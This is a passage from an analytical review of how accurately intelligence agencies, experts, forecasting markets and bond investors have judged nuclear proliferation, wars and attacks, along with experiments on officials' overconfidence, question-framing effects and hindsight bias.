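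Miller and Schneider also both assessed one of those later documents, the 1974 estimate. Miller found 89 percent of its testable judgements correct, yet Schneider counts it among the overestimates. Both can be right, because most countries never try to build a bomb, so analysts can judge most countries correctly and still badly overestimate how many will try. Suppose a survey covers 20 countries and predicts that six will seek weapons, but only four do, all of them among the six. The analysts are right about 18 countries, or 90 percent, but have predicted 50 percent too many proliferators.

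Schneider thinks analysts overestimate when they lack good evidence of what a government wants, because they then rely on what they can see, such as reactors and laboratories, and assume that a state able to build a bomb will eventually choose to. In 1974 analysts had no reliable information on Taiwan's plans but predicted that it would probably have nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s, which it never acquired. In 1985 the National Intelligence Council, a senior US panel, similarly found that the estimates had tended to assume that a country's recent technical progress would continue at the same rate, which made a bomb look inevitable.

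This theory fits the improvement of the 1960s, when diplomats and spies had easy access to most of the countries. Schneider admits that the theory is hard to test because the declassified surveys leave out most of the evidence and reasoning behind each judgement. He also says that his results hold after he allows for warnings that led Washington to prevent proliferation, but he does not explain in the chapter how he did this.

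Officials and outside experts could be more alarmed than the analysts. In January 1965, after China's first nuclear test, a committee led by the former defence official Roswell Gilpatric told President Lyndon Johnson that if India and Japan followed China, the spread of nuclear weapons probably could not be stopped. The CIA had given the committee a much less alarming paper, in which it judged that Israel had probably decided not to build the bomb. The committee exaggerated the general danger, but the CIA underestimated Israel, which had a bomb within a few years.

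### Bollfrass's opposite result

Alexander Bollfrass found that agencies have underestimated nuclear programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated them since the 1960s, which seems to contradict Schneider outright. His study *The Half-Lives of Others* covers American, British, East German and several other European agencies, and concentrates on the West German, Chinese, Indian, Argentine and Pakistani programmes. He concludes that the agencies were generally good at assessing nuclear programmes and more likely to understate the risk than to inflate it.

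But the ratio covers only wrong estimates, which made up less than a tenth of the British and US total. If the same ratio holds for those two countries, at most about 91 of every 1,000 estimates would be too low and 9 too high, a difference of about 8 percent of the total. Continental European agencies, by his count, were wrong in half of their estimates. His article in Good Authority gives neither the number of estimates nor the scoring rules, so readers cannot work out how uncertain the ratio is.

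Schneider offers one reason for the high accuracy. He counted only predictions, while Bollfrass also scored how well agencies tracked past and current nuclear activity. It is easier to say whether a country has a reactor now than whether it will want a bomb in ten years.

The treatment of cautious language may be another reason. In a later article, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. He included only full assessments that an agency or government body had issued in its own name to senior decision-makers, and he commented on each. He called a US estimate of April 1966 "vague but accurate", whereas Miller discarded judgements that were too vague to test. If Miller had counted all 54 of his vague judgements as correct, his share of correct judgements would have risen from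 78 to 83 percent. Bollfrass also noticed that West German intelligence reported facts about India with so little analysis that it had few chances to be wrong.

The later article does not repeat the ten-to-one result. Bollfrass found that a minority of the judgements were clear overestimates, and that agencies habitually inflated the risk only when they expected an arms race. After China's nuclear test in 1964, analysts expected India to do the same, and several times they exaggerated how quickly it could. By the early 1970s, the same belief had made them complacent. They thought India would build weapons only if it felt more threatened by China or Pakistan, and they gave no warning of its nuclear test in May 1974. They had also assumed that India would keep its promises to foreign suppliers, but it took the plutonium for the test from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

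Bollfrass disagrees with Schneider about whether better information about intent solves the problem. In Bollfrass's two cases, more raw intelligence on what a government wanted did not reliably give analysts a clearer picture. India was an open democracy with a noisy public debate about the bomb, and analysts had to decide which voices mattered. Two cases are too few to refute Schneider, but they suggest that access to such intelligence helps less when leaders are undecided.

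### India under two definitions

India called its 1974 explosion peaceful and did not turn the device into a usable weapon. According to Bollfrass, it committed to military explosives around 1980, decided on an arsenal in 1989 and could deliver weapons from about 1990. Researchers scoring an estimate therefore have to decide when India "went nuclear", and their choice can change whether the estimate counts as too early or too late.

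The table covers three forecasts of what India would decide, with "better than even" counted as 60 percent and "unlikely" as 20 percent. It scores them under two rules. The first counts the forecast event as having happened if India worked on any nuclear explosive in the period, and the second only if India decided to build an arsenal. Positive errors mean that analysts underestimated India.

| Forecast | Probability of weapons | Error if any explosive counts | Error if only an arsenal counts |
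|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1964: better than even that India would decide on weapons within a few years | 60 percent | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Britain, 1969: unlikely that India would start a weapons programme within five years | 20 percent | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Britain, December 1973: a decision to develop weapons unlikely | 20 percent | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Average | 33 percent | +0.67 | −0.33 |

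Under the first rule, the analysts underestimated India by 67 percentage points, and under the second they overestimated it by 33. Reading "unlikely" as 10 percent, or "better than even" as 55 percent, would not change the direction of either error.

Scholars have judged similar forecasts about India differently. Schneider treats the October 1964 forecast as an overestimate because India did not soon build weapons. Bollfrass counts as correct a very similar CIA forecast from that December, which gave "a good chance" of an Indian weapons programme in the next few years. Miller took his list of states that sought the bomb from a published dataset and found 15 of 18 judgements about India correct.

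Neither rule is fair to every forecast. The British report of December 1973 distinguished weapons from peaceful explosives and said that India "may develop" peaceful explosives. Bollfrass considers the report prescient, but a coder who counts any explosive would record it as one of the largest misses in the table. The word "may" is also too vague to give the analysts any credit for.

The answer changes again when estimates of technical progress are scored. In 1965 British intelligence thought India could test a nuclear device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, and in 1966 US agencies said within a year. Bollfrass judges that both overstated India's ability. After several more years of building reactors, India formally resumed work on a device in 1972 and still needed until May 1974 to test it. A study of technical estimates would therefore find threat inflation in the 1960s, while a study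 of whether analysts foresaw the test would find threat deflation a few years later.

The choice of dataset matters unusually much for India, which took sixteen years to get from its first explosion to a deliverable weapon. It matters less across all countries. When Miller replaced his dataset with another scholar's, the share of correct judgements fell only from 78 to 75 percent, and the false positives were still concentrated in the 1950s.

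### Comparing what the studies counted

Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, scored estimates country by country. *Weapons grade*, an article by Geoff Koch in the University of Chicago's magazine, describes his research as of 2010. Montgomery had reviewed US estimates of 16 suspected weapons programmes, from Germany's in the 1940s to Iraq's in the 1990s, and found that the agencies had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine. He thought that existing policy often distorted the analysis, since warnings became more alarming as relations with a country worsened. Schneider cites the study of country estimates that Montgomery published with Adam Mount in 2014 as further evidence that overestimation is the rule. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an earlier conference paper on the subject, had stressed that some programmes were overestimated and others underestimated.

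| Study | What it scored | Period | Countries | Unit of count | Main direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Intent to acquire weapons | 1957–66 | 34, mostly allies and neutrals | Judgement | Too high in 1957–58, no clear direction later |
| Schneider | States predicted to pursue or acquire weapons | 1957–91 | Worldwide | Survey | Too high in 8 of 12 |
| Montgomery, 2010 | Capability | 1940s–1990s | 16 suspected of seeking weapons | Country | Too high in 9 of 16 |
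| Bollfrass, *The Half-Lives of Others* | Present activity and future potential | Cold War | Mainly five programmes | Estimate | Usually right; errors mostly too low |

Countries get very different weights depending on what a study counts. India accounts for 18 of Miller's judgements and Pakistan for two, but a study of countries would count each once. Schneider's method counts a survey as one overestimate whether it is wrong about one country or five. Bollfrass focuses on five programmes, which gives more weight to states that built the bomb or came close. Analysts can miss real progress in such states, while a worldwide survey includes dozens of states about which the only possible mistake is a false alarm.

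The evidence is mixed on whether analysts exaggerate how many states want the bomb but underestimate how fast the determined ones will get it. The Soviet test of 1949 and the Iraqi programme that inspectors uncovered in 1991 fit this pattern. Argentina partly fits. US agencies judged in 1982 that nuclear weapons would not be worth the effort for Argentina, but gave no warning of a secret uranium enrichment plant before the government announced it in 1983. However, Montgomery found mostly overestimates among states suspected of seeking weapons, and forecasts overstated how fast India would make technical progress. The pattern is plausible for well-hidden programmes, but nobody has tested it on a list of programmes chosen without regard to how the estimates turned out.

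Researchers have classed the same country, North Korea, as both overestimated and underestimated. Montgomery counted it among the countries whose capabilities the United States had overestimated, partly because he doubted American claims that it was enriching uranium on a large scale. Bollfrass says US intelligence underestimated it. In November 2010, a few months after Montgomery presented his results, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern enrichment plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The plant made the American claims of 2002 harder to dismiss as exaggeration, though it did not prove that they had been right about the pace of the work.

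## Probability forecasts of wars and attacks

Researchers disagree about the nuclear estimates partly because analysts wrote them in words, which scorers interpret differently. Numerical forecasts leave less room for such disputes. Several studies have scored numerical forecasts by intelligence analysts, outside experts and traders, but few examined wars and attacks separately.

### Canadian intelligence reports

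Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. Mandel explained in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that Barnes ran the analysts' division and had given them a list of probability terms, each with its own number, so nobody had to guess later what probability each term meant. Barnes was helping to grade his own division, but two experts from outside it judged which events had happened.

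Excluding forecasts of exactly 50 percent, 94 percent of the analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. For a randomly chosen pair of one event that happened and one that didn't, the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened about 94 percent of the time. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in Philip Tetlock's 2005 study. On average, their probabilities were within one percentage point of how often the events happened.

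Their main fault was underconfidence, with probabilities too close to 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by replacing each forecast f with

t = fᵃ / [fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ]

The correction worked best when a was 2.2, which changes a 75 percent forecast to 92 percent and a 25 percent forecast to 8 percent. It reduced the typical gap between forecast and frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and officials.

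If the analysts treated attacks like other unlikely events, they probably rated most attacks as slightly more likely than they were. The scale may have contributed, because it offered nothing between 0 and 10 percent. In one published example, an analyst gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. If she had thought the chance was 2 percent, she would have had to either overstate it or call a war impossible. The correction makes this problem worse, because when Mandel and Barnes rounded the corrected forecasts to the nearest point on the scale, 10 percent became 0. That improves the average score, but a government would be unwise to treat every war given a 10 percent chance as impossible.

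Mandel and Barnes did not report results for wars and attacks separately. Their published dataset lists the difficulty, importance and time frame of each forecast, but not its subject. A serious error about attacks could therefore go unnoticed. Suppose 30 of the 1,514 forecasts concerned attacks, the analysts gave each attack a 10 percent chance, and nine took place instead of the expected three. The analysts would have put the danger at a third of its true level, but the six extra attacks would change the overall average error by only 0.4 percentage points. The study period also includes the start of the Arab uprisings, which surprised many governments, and the published results do not show how well the analysts forecast them.

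In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes extended the work by translating analysts' words into numbers themselves. They could translate 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts, and again found good accuracy and underconfidence. Easy questions do not seem to explain the result, since the most prominent judgements in the reports were as accurate as the rest. The other 1,609 forecasts (44 percent) were too vague to translate. Even when Mandel and Barnes treated each of these as a 50 percent forecast, the analysts did much better than guesswork. But analysts may use vague words such as "could" for dangers they consider remote but want to mention. If so, the translated forecasts leave out many of the warnings most relevant to whether experts underestimate adversaries.

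Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. Analysts were accurate and underconfident whether or not they had attached numbers to their forecasts. However, accuracy fell substantially if readers interpreted the probability words for themselves. An official can therefore underestimate a threat that the analyst judged correctly.

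### American reports and an internal market

A smaller American study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), found a clear tendency towards overestimation. It drew 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Five experienced analysts, at most four per question, read the reports and wrote down the probability that each report seemed to imply. The same questions went to a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies, where staff used points to buy and sell shares in possible outcomes. Each share's price served as the group's probability.

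The number of events in each row below follows from the percentages that Stastny and Lehner give.

| Forecast | Reports: questions | Reports: events that happened | Market: questions | Market: events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 percent | 19 | 4 | 33 | 1 |
| 20–40 percent | 29 | 1 | 35 | 4 |
| 40–60 percent | 22 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 60–80 percent | 24 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| 80–100 percent | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
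| All | 99 | 18 | 99 | 18 |

If we take the midpoint of each forecast's range, the reports implied that about 43 of the events would happen and the market implied about 35. Only 18 happened, so the reports were too high by roughly 25 percentage points on average and the market by roughly 17.

The reports' lowest forecasts, by contrast, were too low. Four of the 19 events rated below 20 percent took place, when about two would be expected. Analysts can therefore overestimate the likelihood of events in general and still underestimate the ones that commissions of inquiry later investigate. But a result at least this high would occur by chance about one time in nine, and the market's lowest forecasts do not show the same error.

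Stastny and Lehner do not say how many questions concerned violence. They illustrate their method with a fictional report that warns of "widespread fighting" between two groups. The matching question asks about a clash that kills at least 100 people within a week, including at least ten on each side. Fighting that killed 60 people would fit the warning but count as a non-event. Some of the apparent overestimation may come from turning broad warnings into narrow questions. That can't explain all of it, because the market's traders saw the narrow wording and still gave probabilities that were too high.

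The market's forecasts were on average 11 percentage points closer to the outcomes than the reports' forecasts. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, doubted that this showed the value of pooling many people's opinions. Before reading each report, the five readers had also given their own forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.194 (lower is better), against 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the probabilities they inferred from the reports. Mandel also found that the readers' interpretations of a report resembled their prior opinions, so the figures for the reports partly reflect those opinions.

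He noticed that the readers' forecasts were also too high, an error that researchers associate with giving too little weight to base rates when events are rare. This seems to have made the forecasts less accurate, since a forecaster who answered 0 percent to every question would have scored about 0.18, roughly as well as the market. But that forecaster would have given a government no warning of any of the 18 events.

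Base rates may also help explain the difference from Canada. Mandel and Barnes's figures imply that either about 40 or about 60 percent of the events in their set happened, compared with 18 percent in the American set. If forecasters in both countries tend to stay too close to 50 percent, their errors above and below 50 percent largely cancel when about half of all events happen, and researchers see only underconfidence. When few events happen, most of the errors are overestimates. Wars and large attacks are rarer than the events in either set, so forecasters with this habit would overestimate their probability even more. The habit cannot fully explain the American results, since only a third of the events that the reports rated at 60 to 80 percent happened. Stastny and Lehner thought their questions were also unusually difficult.

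### The Lugar survey

Outside experts have forecast much more dramatic events. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire on weapons of mass destruction to 132 specialists, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reported that the 82 who answered the question about a nuclear attack saw, on average, a 16.4 percent chance of one somewhere in the world within five years. But 32 of them put the chance at 5 percent or less, and nine put it at 50 percent or more.

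The ten-year forecasts expired around the start of 2015. The averages for biological and chemical attacks come from the American research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL (2024).

| Type of attack | Average forecast for ten years | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 29.2 percent | None |
| Radiological | 40 percent | None on a large scale |
| Biological | 32.6 percent | None on a large scale |
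| Chemical | 30.5 percent | Sarin attack near Damascus, August 2013 |

Together, the four forecasts imply 1.3 kinds of attack, and one occurred. By this count the experts did not exaggerate much, but the count depends on which attacks qualify. Killers poisoned the Russian exile Alexander Litvinenko with radioactive polonium in London in 2006, and in 2013 letters containing the toxin ricin were sent to American officials. If these count as radiological and biological attacks, three of the four kinds occurred and the experts greatly underestimated the danger. The count also depends on location. Johns Hopkins APL quotes a passage that wrongly describes the forecasts as risks to the United States. On that reading, the Damascus attack would not count, and all four forecasts would look too high.

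The absence of a nuclear attack is weak evidence about whether 29 percent was reasonable, because an expert who gives that probability also gives a 71 percent chance of no attack. If we had initially found this expert and a sceptic who said 2 percent equally credible, then after ten years without an attack we should favour the sceptic by only about 58 to 42. Even over the twenty years to 2025, a constant risk of 16.4 percent every five years would have left a 49 percent chance of no nuclear attack.

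When a forecast event does not happen, this is stronger evidence against a high probability estimate than a low one. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told a congressional hearing that he saw a 20 percent chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year, not counting dirty bombs, though he added that the figure could be 10 percent. A writer for Arms Control Wonk (2007), a nuclear policy blog, pointed out that a 20 percent annual risk compounds to nearly 90 percent over ten years, and put the risk about ten times lower. At a constant 20 percent a year, the chance of no such explosion between 2007 and 2026 would be about 1.4 percent, but Garwin was speaking about only one year. Scouras found in *Framing the Questions* that analysts' estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism differ widely.

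The same survey offers a better test, because Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

| Period | Replies | Average forecast | Median forecast | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 83 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 10 years | 77 | 4.0 | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| 20 years | 63 | 7.5 | 6 | 0 or 1 |

The only candidate for a new nuclear state is North Korea, which first tested a bomb in October 2006. It had announced in February 2005 that it already had nuclear weapons, so some respondents may not have counted it as new. Either way, 69 of the 77 experts who answered the ten-year question gave too high a number, as did 60 of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question. This is much stronger evidence of exaggeration than the absence of a nuclear attack, because almost all the experts were wrong and their errors were larger over the longer period. Schneider similarly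 found that US agencies usually expected too many states to seek the bomb.

Lugar chose experts from the left and the right but warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Almost four-fifths of respondents wanted their country to spend more on preventing the spread of such weapons, and none thought it spent too much. People who believe a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, so the sample may have been biased towards alarm. Some respondents later noticed the gap themselves, and one called the findings pessimistic in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), as the five-year deadline approached.

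### Another 11 September and a major cyberattack

From 2006 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, and the magazine Foreign Policy ran surveys called the Terrorism Index. Each time they questioned more than 100 American security experts, many of them former senior officials. In an edition before 2008, 64 percent thought another attack like that of 11 September 2001 was likely or certain in the United States within five years, and 82 percent thought one was likely or certain within ten. In Foreign Policy's *The Terrorism Index 2008* (2008), 71 percent expected an attack on that scale within ten years.

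No such attack had taken place in the United States by 2018, and none has since. The 82 percent is a share of experts, not a probability, but it sets a rough lower limit on their average forecast. If "likely" means at least 50 percent, the average was at least 41 percent even if everyone else put the chance at zero, and it was probably higher.

The repeated surveys add little to the test because their forecast periods overlap. The ten-year periods that began in 2006, 2007 and 2008 all include 2008 to 2016, so one large attack in 2012 would have appeared to confirm all three forecasts. Better security might also have prevented attacks that the experts were right to expect. But TradeArabia's *Experts see more dangerous world for Americans* (2007) reported that most of the 108 experts in that year's second survey expected an attack despite substantial improvements in American security, so they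 had taken at least some precautions into account.

The same experts who exaggerated the chance of a catastrophe were broadly correct about smaller attacks. In 2008, 85 percent of them expected an attack within ten years similar to the 2004 Madrid train bombings or the 2005 London bombings. In June 2016 a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, close to the 52 killed in London. A shooting by one man may not count as similar to coordinated bombings, but the forecast was at least nearly right.

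In 2014 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked more than 1,600 technology experts and other interested people whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have caused widespread harm to a nation's security and its capacity to defend itself and its people. Pew defined widespread harm as significant loss of life, or losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Of those who answered, 61 percent said yes.

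The nearest candidate is NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017 and that spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. This falls short of "tens of billions", and the attack did not leave any country unable to defend itself, so under a strict reading the majority was wrong. The question was about a single major attack, which excludes the combined losses from years of stolen commercial and military secrets, though these could be larger. Respondents were not asked for probabilities, and one doubtful outcome is not enough to measure how far off the 61 percent were.

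### Tournaments, platforms and Ukraine

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems because they ask many precise questions with short deadlines. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers in a contest sponsored by US intelligence. The volunteers answered 344 questions over three years and were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, mostly when they were nearly certain. Training and teamwork combined reduced this to 1 point. Unlike most of the experts in Lugar's survey, the volunteers received quick feedback and knew their forecasts would be scored. The result concerns confidence in general, so it does not show whether the volunteers underestimated threats.

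Between December 2021 and late January 2022, the Teaching, Research and International Policy project at William & Mary, an American university, asked several hundred international relations scholars whether Russia would use further military force in Ukraine within the next year. Somewhat more than half said yes, about a fifth said no, and the rest were unsure. Russia invaded in February 2022, so most scholars who took a position were right, without seeing the secret evidence that had convinced US and British officials. But a scholar who expected only a small operation in eastern Ukraine would also have said yes, so the poll does not show how many foresaw an attack on Kyiv.

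On Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' probabilities, estimates of an invasion rose during January and February, particularly after the White House warned on 11 February that an attack could come at any time. When a forecast rises over time, its score depends on the date at which it is scored. A group that moved from 40 percent in December to 90 percent on the eve of the war would have an error of 60 percentage points on the first date and 10 on the second. The December figure might have been reasonable if Putin had not yet decided to invade. To test whether Metaculus users tended to underestimate the probability of war, a researcher would have to score their forecasts for many crises at a fixed interval before the outcome, including crises that did not lead to war.

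In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) analysed 1,141 questions that the Hypermind market settled between May 2014 and July 2026. Prices matched the frequency of events to within one percentage point on average. Hypermind published this evaluation of its own market, and the average combines armed conflict with other topics.

### Wars in the price of government bonds

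Chadefaux studied bond yields between 1816 and 2007 and concluded that investors underestimated the risk of war. This is important evidence on the other side, because investors lose money when they misjudge the risk and so have a stronger reason than survey respondents to judge it accurately. He also found that investors had not become better at this in two centuries, and that wars involving democracies were especially hard for them to foresee.

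A bond usually loses value when its government goes to war, since the government may borrow heavily, allow inflation or fail to repay. Because prices fall at the outbreak even when investors have judged the risk correctly, a researcher has to look at crises that ended peacefully as well. Let L be the amount that a war takes off the price, q the probability investors give to war, and p the share of crises that end in one. During a crisis the price stands qL below its normal level. It falls by another (1 − q)L if war comes and rises by qL if it doesn't. Over all crises the average change is

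−p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)qL = (q − p)L

If investors estimate the chance of war correctly on average, their gains and losses cancel out. Suppose they put the chance at 20 percent when 30 percent of crises end in war, and bonds are worth ten points less in war than in peace. Bonds will then lose an average of one point per crisis. A persistent average loss would be evidence that investors underestimate the risk of war.

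Investors can suffer the same loss if they judge the likelihood of war correctly but underestimate how long or expensive it will be, as many people did in 1914. The price then falls at the outbreak because L was larger than they thought. Prices may also be unavailable when researchers need them most, as when the London Stock Exchange closed at the end of July 1914 and did not reopen until January 1915. Investors also dislike assets that lose value in a war, so they pay less for them than the odds alone would justify. This makes investors seem to think war is more likely than they do, which should hide some underestimation.

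Chadefaux suggested that investors' forecasts may also affect whether a war happens. If a fall in bond prices alerts governments to the danger, they may negotiate and prevent the war. The wars that still break out would then be disproportionately those that few people expected, and investors would look worse at foreseeing wars than they are. The same problem arises when a warning prevents an attack.

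### How the errors compare

The table gives the direction of error for each group. Only some of these results concern threats specifically.

| Forecasters | What they forecast | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts (Mandel and Barnes) | Political and military events | None on average; unlikely events rated slightly too likely |
| US intelligence reports (Stastny and Lehner) | Mixed events | Too high, except perhaps for the lowest forecasts |
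| US intelligence market (Stastny and Lehner) | The same events | Too high |
| Experts in the survey by Lugar | New nuclear states | Much too high |
| Experts in the survey by Lugar | Attacks with four kinds of weapon | Depends on which attacks count |
| Terrorism Index experts | Another attack like that of 2001 | Probably too high, but only one outcome |
| Tournament volunteers (Moore and colleagues) | Mixed events | Slightly overconfident; threats not separated |
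| Bond investors (Chadefaux) | Wars | Too low |

Where forecasts leaned clearly in one direction, experts and analysts more often overestimated the probability of events than underestimated it. Similarly, Friedman found that security officials were especially prone to false positives. The bond investors are the exception, and the study of them is the only one in the table organised around wars that broke out.

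Experts can also make both kinds of error at once, because the forecasts cover very different lengths of time. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40 percent chance of war between two countries in the next ten years, when the true chance is 20 percent. If she has no idea when war might start and spreads the risk evenly, she gives each week a chance of about one in a thousand. In the week before an invasion, with troops at the border and field hospitals open, the chance might be 50 percent. Unless she revises her forecast quickly, she will have overestimated the risk over the decade and underestimated it in the week before the invasion.

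## Experiments with national security officials

Forecasting records can show whether analysts' estimates were too high or too low, but they seldom show why. In an experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as the wording of a question, and see whether the answers change. Most such experiments have tested students or members of the public. Friedman surveyed 1,894 national security officials between 2015 and 2023 at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Almost three-quarters were serving military personnel, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. The survey was part of their courses, and more than 90 percent of the officials in most classes took part.

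### Overconfident answers

Each official read 30 to 40 statements and gave the probability that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials made 63,130 judgements in all. Statements that they rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Officials who answered in words instead of numbers were also overconfident, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

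The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. They knew something about the subjects, since statements they rated likely were true more often than those they rated unlikely, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman says he has found similar overconfidence among undergraduates and financial professionals, so it is not limited to people who study adversaries.

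Statements that officials rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. If officials judged attacks the same way, they would badly underestimate the chance of attacks they considered unlikely. But the 32 percent figure also depends on how many of the statements were true overall. Suppose half were. If only 5 percent had been true, there would have been 19 false statements for every true one, and with the same judgments, statements rated 10 percent likely would have been true much less often.

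| Official's answer | Statements true in the survey | Statements true if only 5 percent of all statements were true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 32 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 90 percent | 57 percent | 6.5 percent |

If attacks were that rare, both answers would exaggerate the danger. The last column is only an illustration, because real officials know that attacks are rare and would probably give low answers more often. But it shows that we cannot take the 32 percent as the rate at which officials are surprised by attacks they thought unlikely.

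### Asking about war or about peace

The officials' errors were larger for statements they thought likely. Their estimates were off by 33 points when they said 90 percent and by 22 points when they said 10 percent, which suggested that they believed false statements too readily. But Friedman's phrasing of the statements might have caused this pattern, so he tested it with pairs of opposite questions. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010. He asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. He assigned the two versions at random.

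The average answers to two such questions should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 pairs, the total averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent in 244 of them. Officials leaned towards whichever possibility the question mentioned.

Suppose two groups of officials have the same evidence about a ceasefire, and it justifies a 30 percent chance of attack. If the extra ten points are split equally between the two wordings, officials asked "Will they attack?" will answer 35 percent on average. Those asked "Will the ceasefire hold?" will answer 75 percent, which implies a 25 percent chance of attack. The first group overestimates the threat and the second underestimates it, although both have the same evidence and the same tendency to overestimate whichever outcome they are asked about.

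Leaning towards yes on Friedman's own forecasting questions could reflect optimism or pessimism, depending on the question. One asked whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. They did not, so an official who leaned towards yes was too optimistic. Another asked whether more than ten US soldiers would be killed fighting ISIS within six months, and an official who leaned towards yes expected more danger. We therefore cannot tell from an average over all the questions whether officials underestimate threats.

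He suggests that people may find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, or that they may tend to agree with what a survey puts to them. A habit of agreeing with survey questions might disappear when an intelligence analyst spends a week on a report. If imagination is the cause, the effect may last longer, and it may be stronger for a vivid event such as an invasion than for another quiet month. The test did not compare these two kinds of event, so the equal split in the example above is an assumption.

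Friedman thinks the tendency may contribute to threat inflation. In 2002, for instance, US analysts focused on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons, which may have made them too ready to believe that its aluminium tubes were for centrifuges. But he also connects the tendency with mutual optimism, in which both sides in a war expect to win. A general who asks "Can we win?" and leans towards yes is underestimating the enemy.

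Agencies can reduce the effect by asking for the probability of every possible outcome at once and making the answers add up to 100 percent. They can also give each wording to half of the analysts and combine the results. If a is the average answer to "Will they attack?" and b the average answer to "Will the ceasefire hold?", the balanced estimate is

Chance of attack = (a + 100 − b) / 2

With answers of 35 and 75 percent, this recovers the original 30 percent. It works only if the two wordings distort the answers by the same amount.

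### A two-minute briefing

Friedman also tested whether a short warning could reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials received a briefing that took about two minutes to read. They read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by giving less extreme answers, and they saw a chart of the earlier results. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not receive the briefing.

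The improvement is real but modest, since 0.274 is still worse than always answering 50 percent. The briefed officials' answers were on average 23 points away from 50 percent, compared with 28 points for the others, and Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement to this added caution. The officials mostly became less sure of their answers, rather than better at recognizing which of their beliefs were wrong.

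He advises officials to treat outcomes they think unlikely as closer to 40 percent than to 10 percent. This is reasonable for statements like those in his survey, but it could be very bad advice for forecasting attacks. If one crisis in twenty ends in an attack, an analyst who raised her forecasts from 10 to 40 percent would go from estimating twice the true risk to estimating eight times the true risk.

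### Hindsight after an attack

Experiments can also test the people who judge analysts afterwards. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his early research. He wanted to measure how much knowing the outcome changes a person's view of the evidence. His main paper appeared in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted it as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

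In the first experiment, students in Israel read short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome. Four other groups each read that a different one of these outcomes had occurred, so three of them received false information. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the description.

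| Outcome of the war | Average estimate, outcome not given | Average estimate by students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 percent | 57.2 percent |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 percent | 38.4 percent |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 percent | 48.0 percent |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 percent | 27.0 percent |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across several such events. The estimate rose every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students also found false outcomes more likely, so the rise cannot simply be due to the true outcome being obvious from the description.

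Students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. They read that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A warning can look clearer after an attack for the same reason. Tokyo's 1941 request for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, for example, seems more significant now that we know Japan attacked there.

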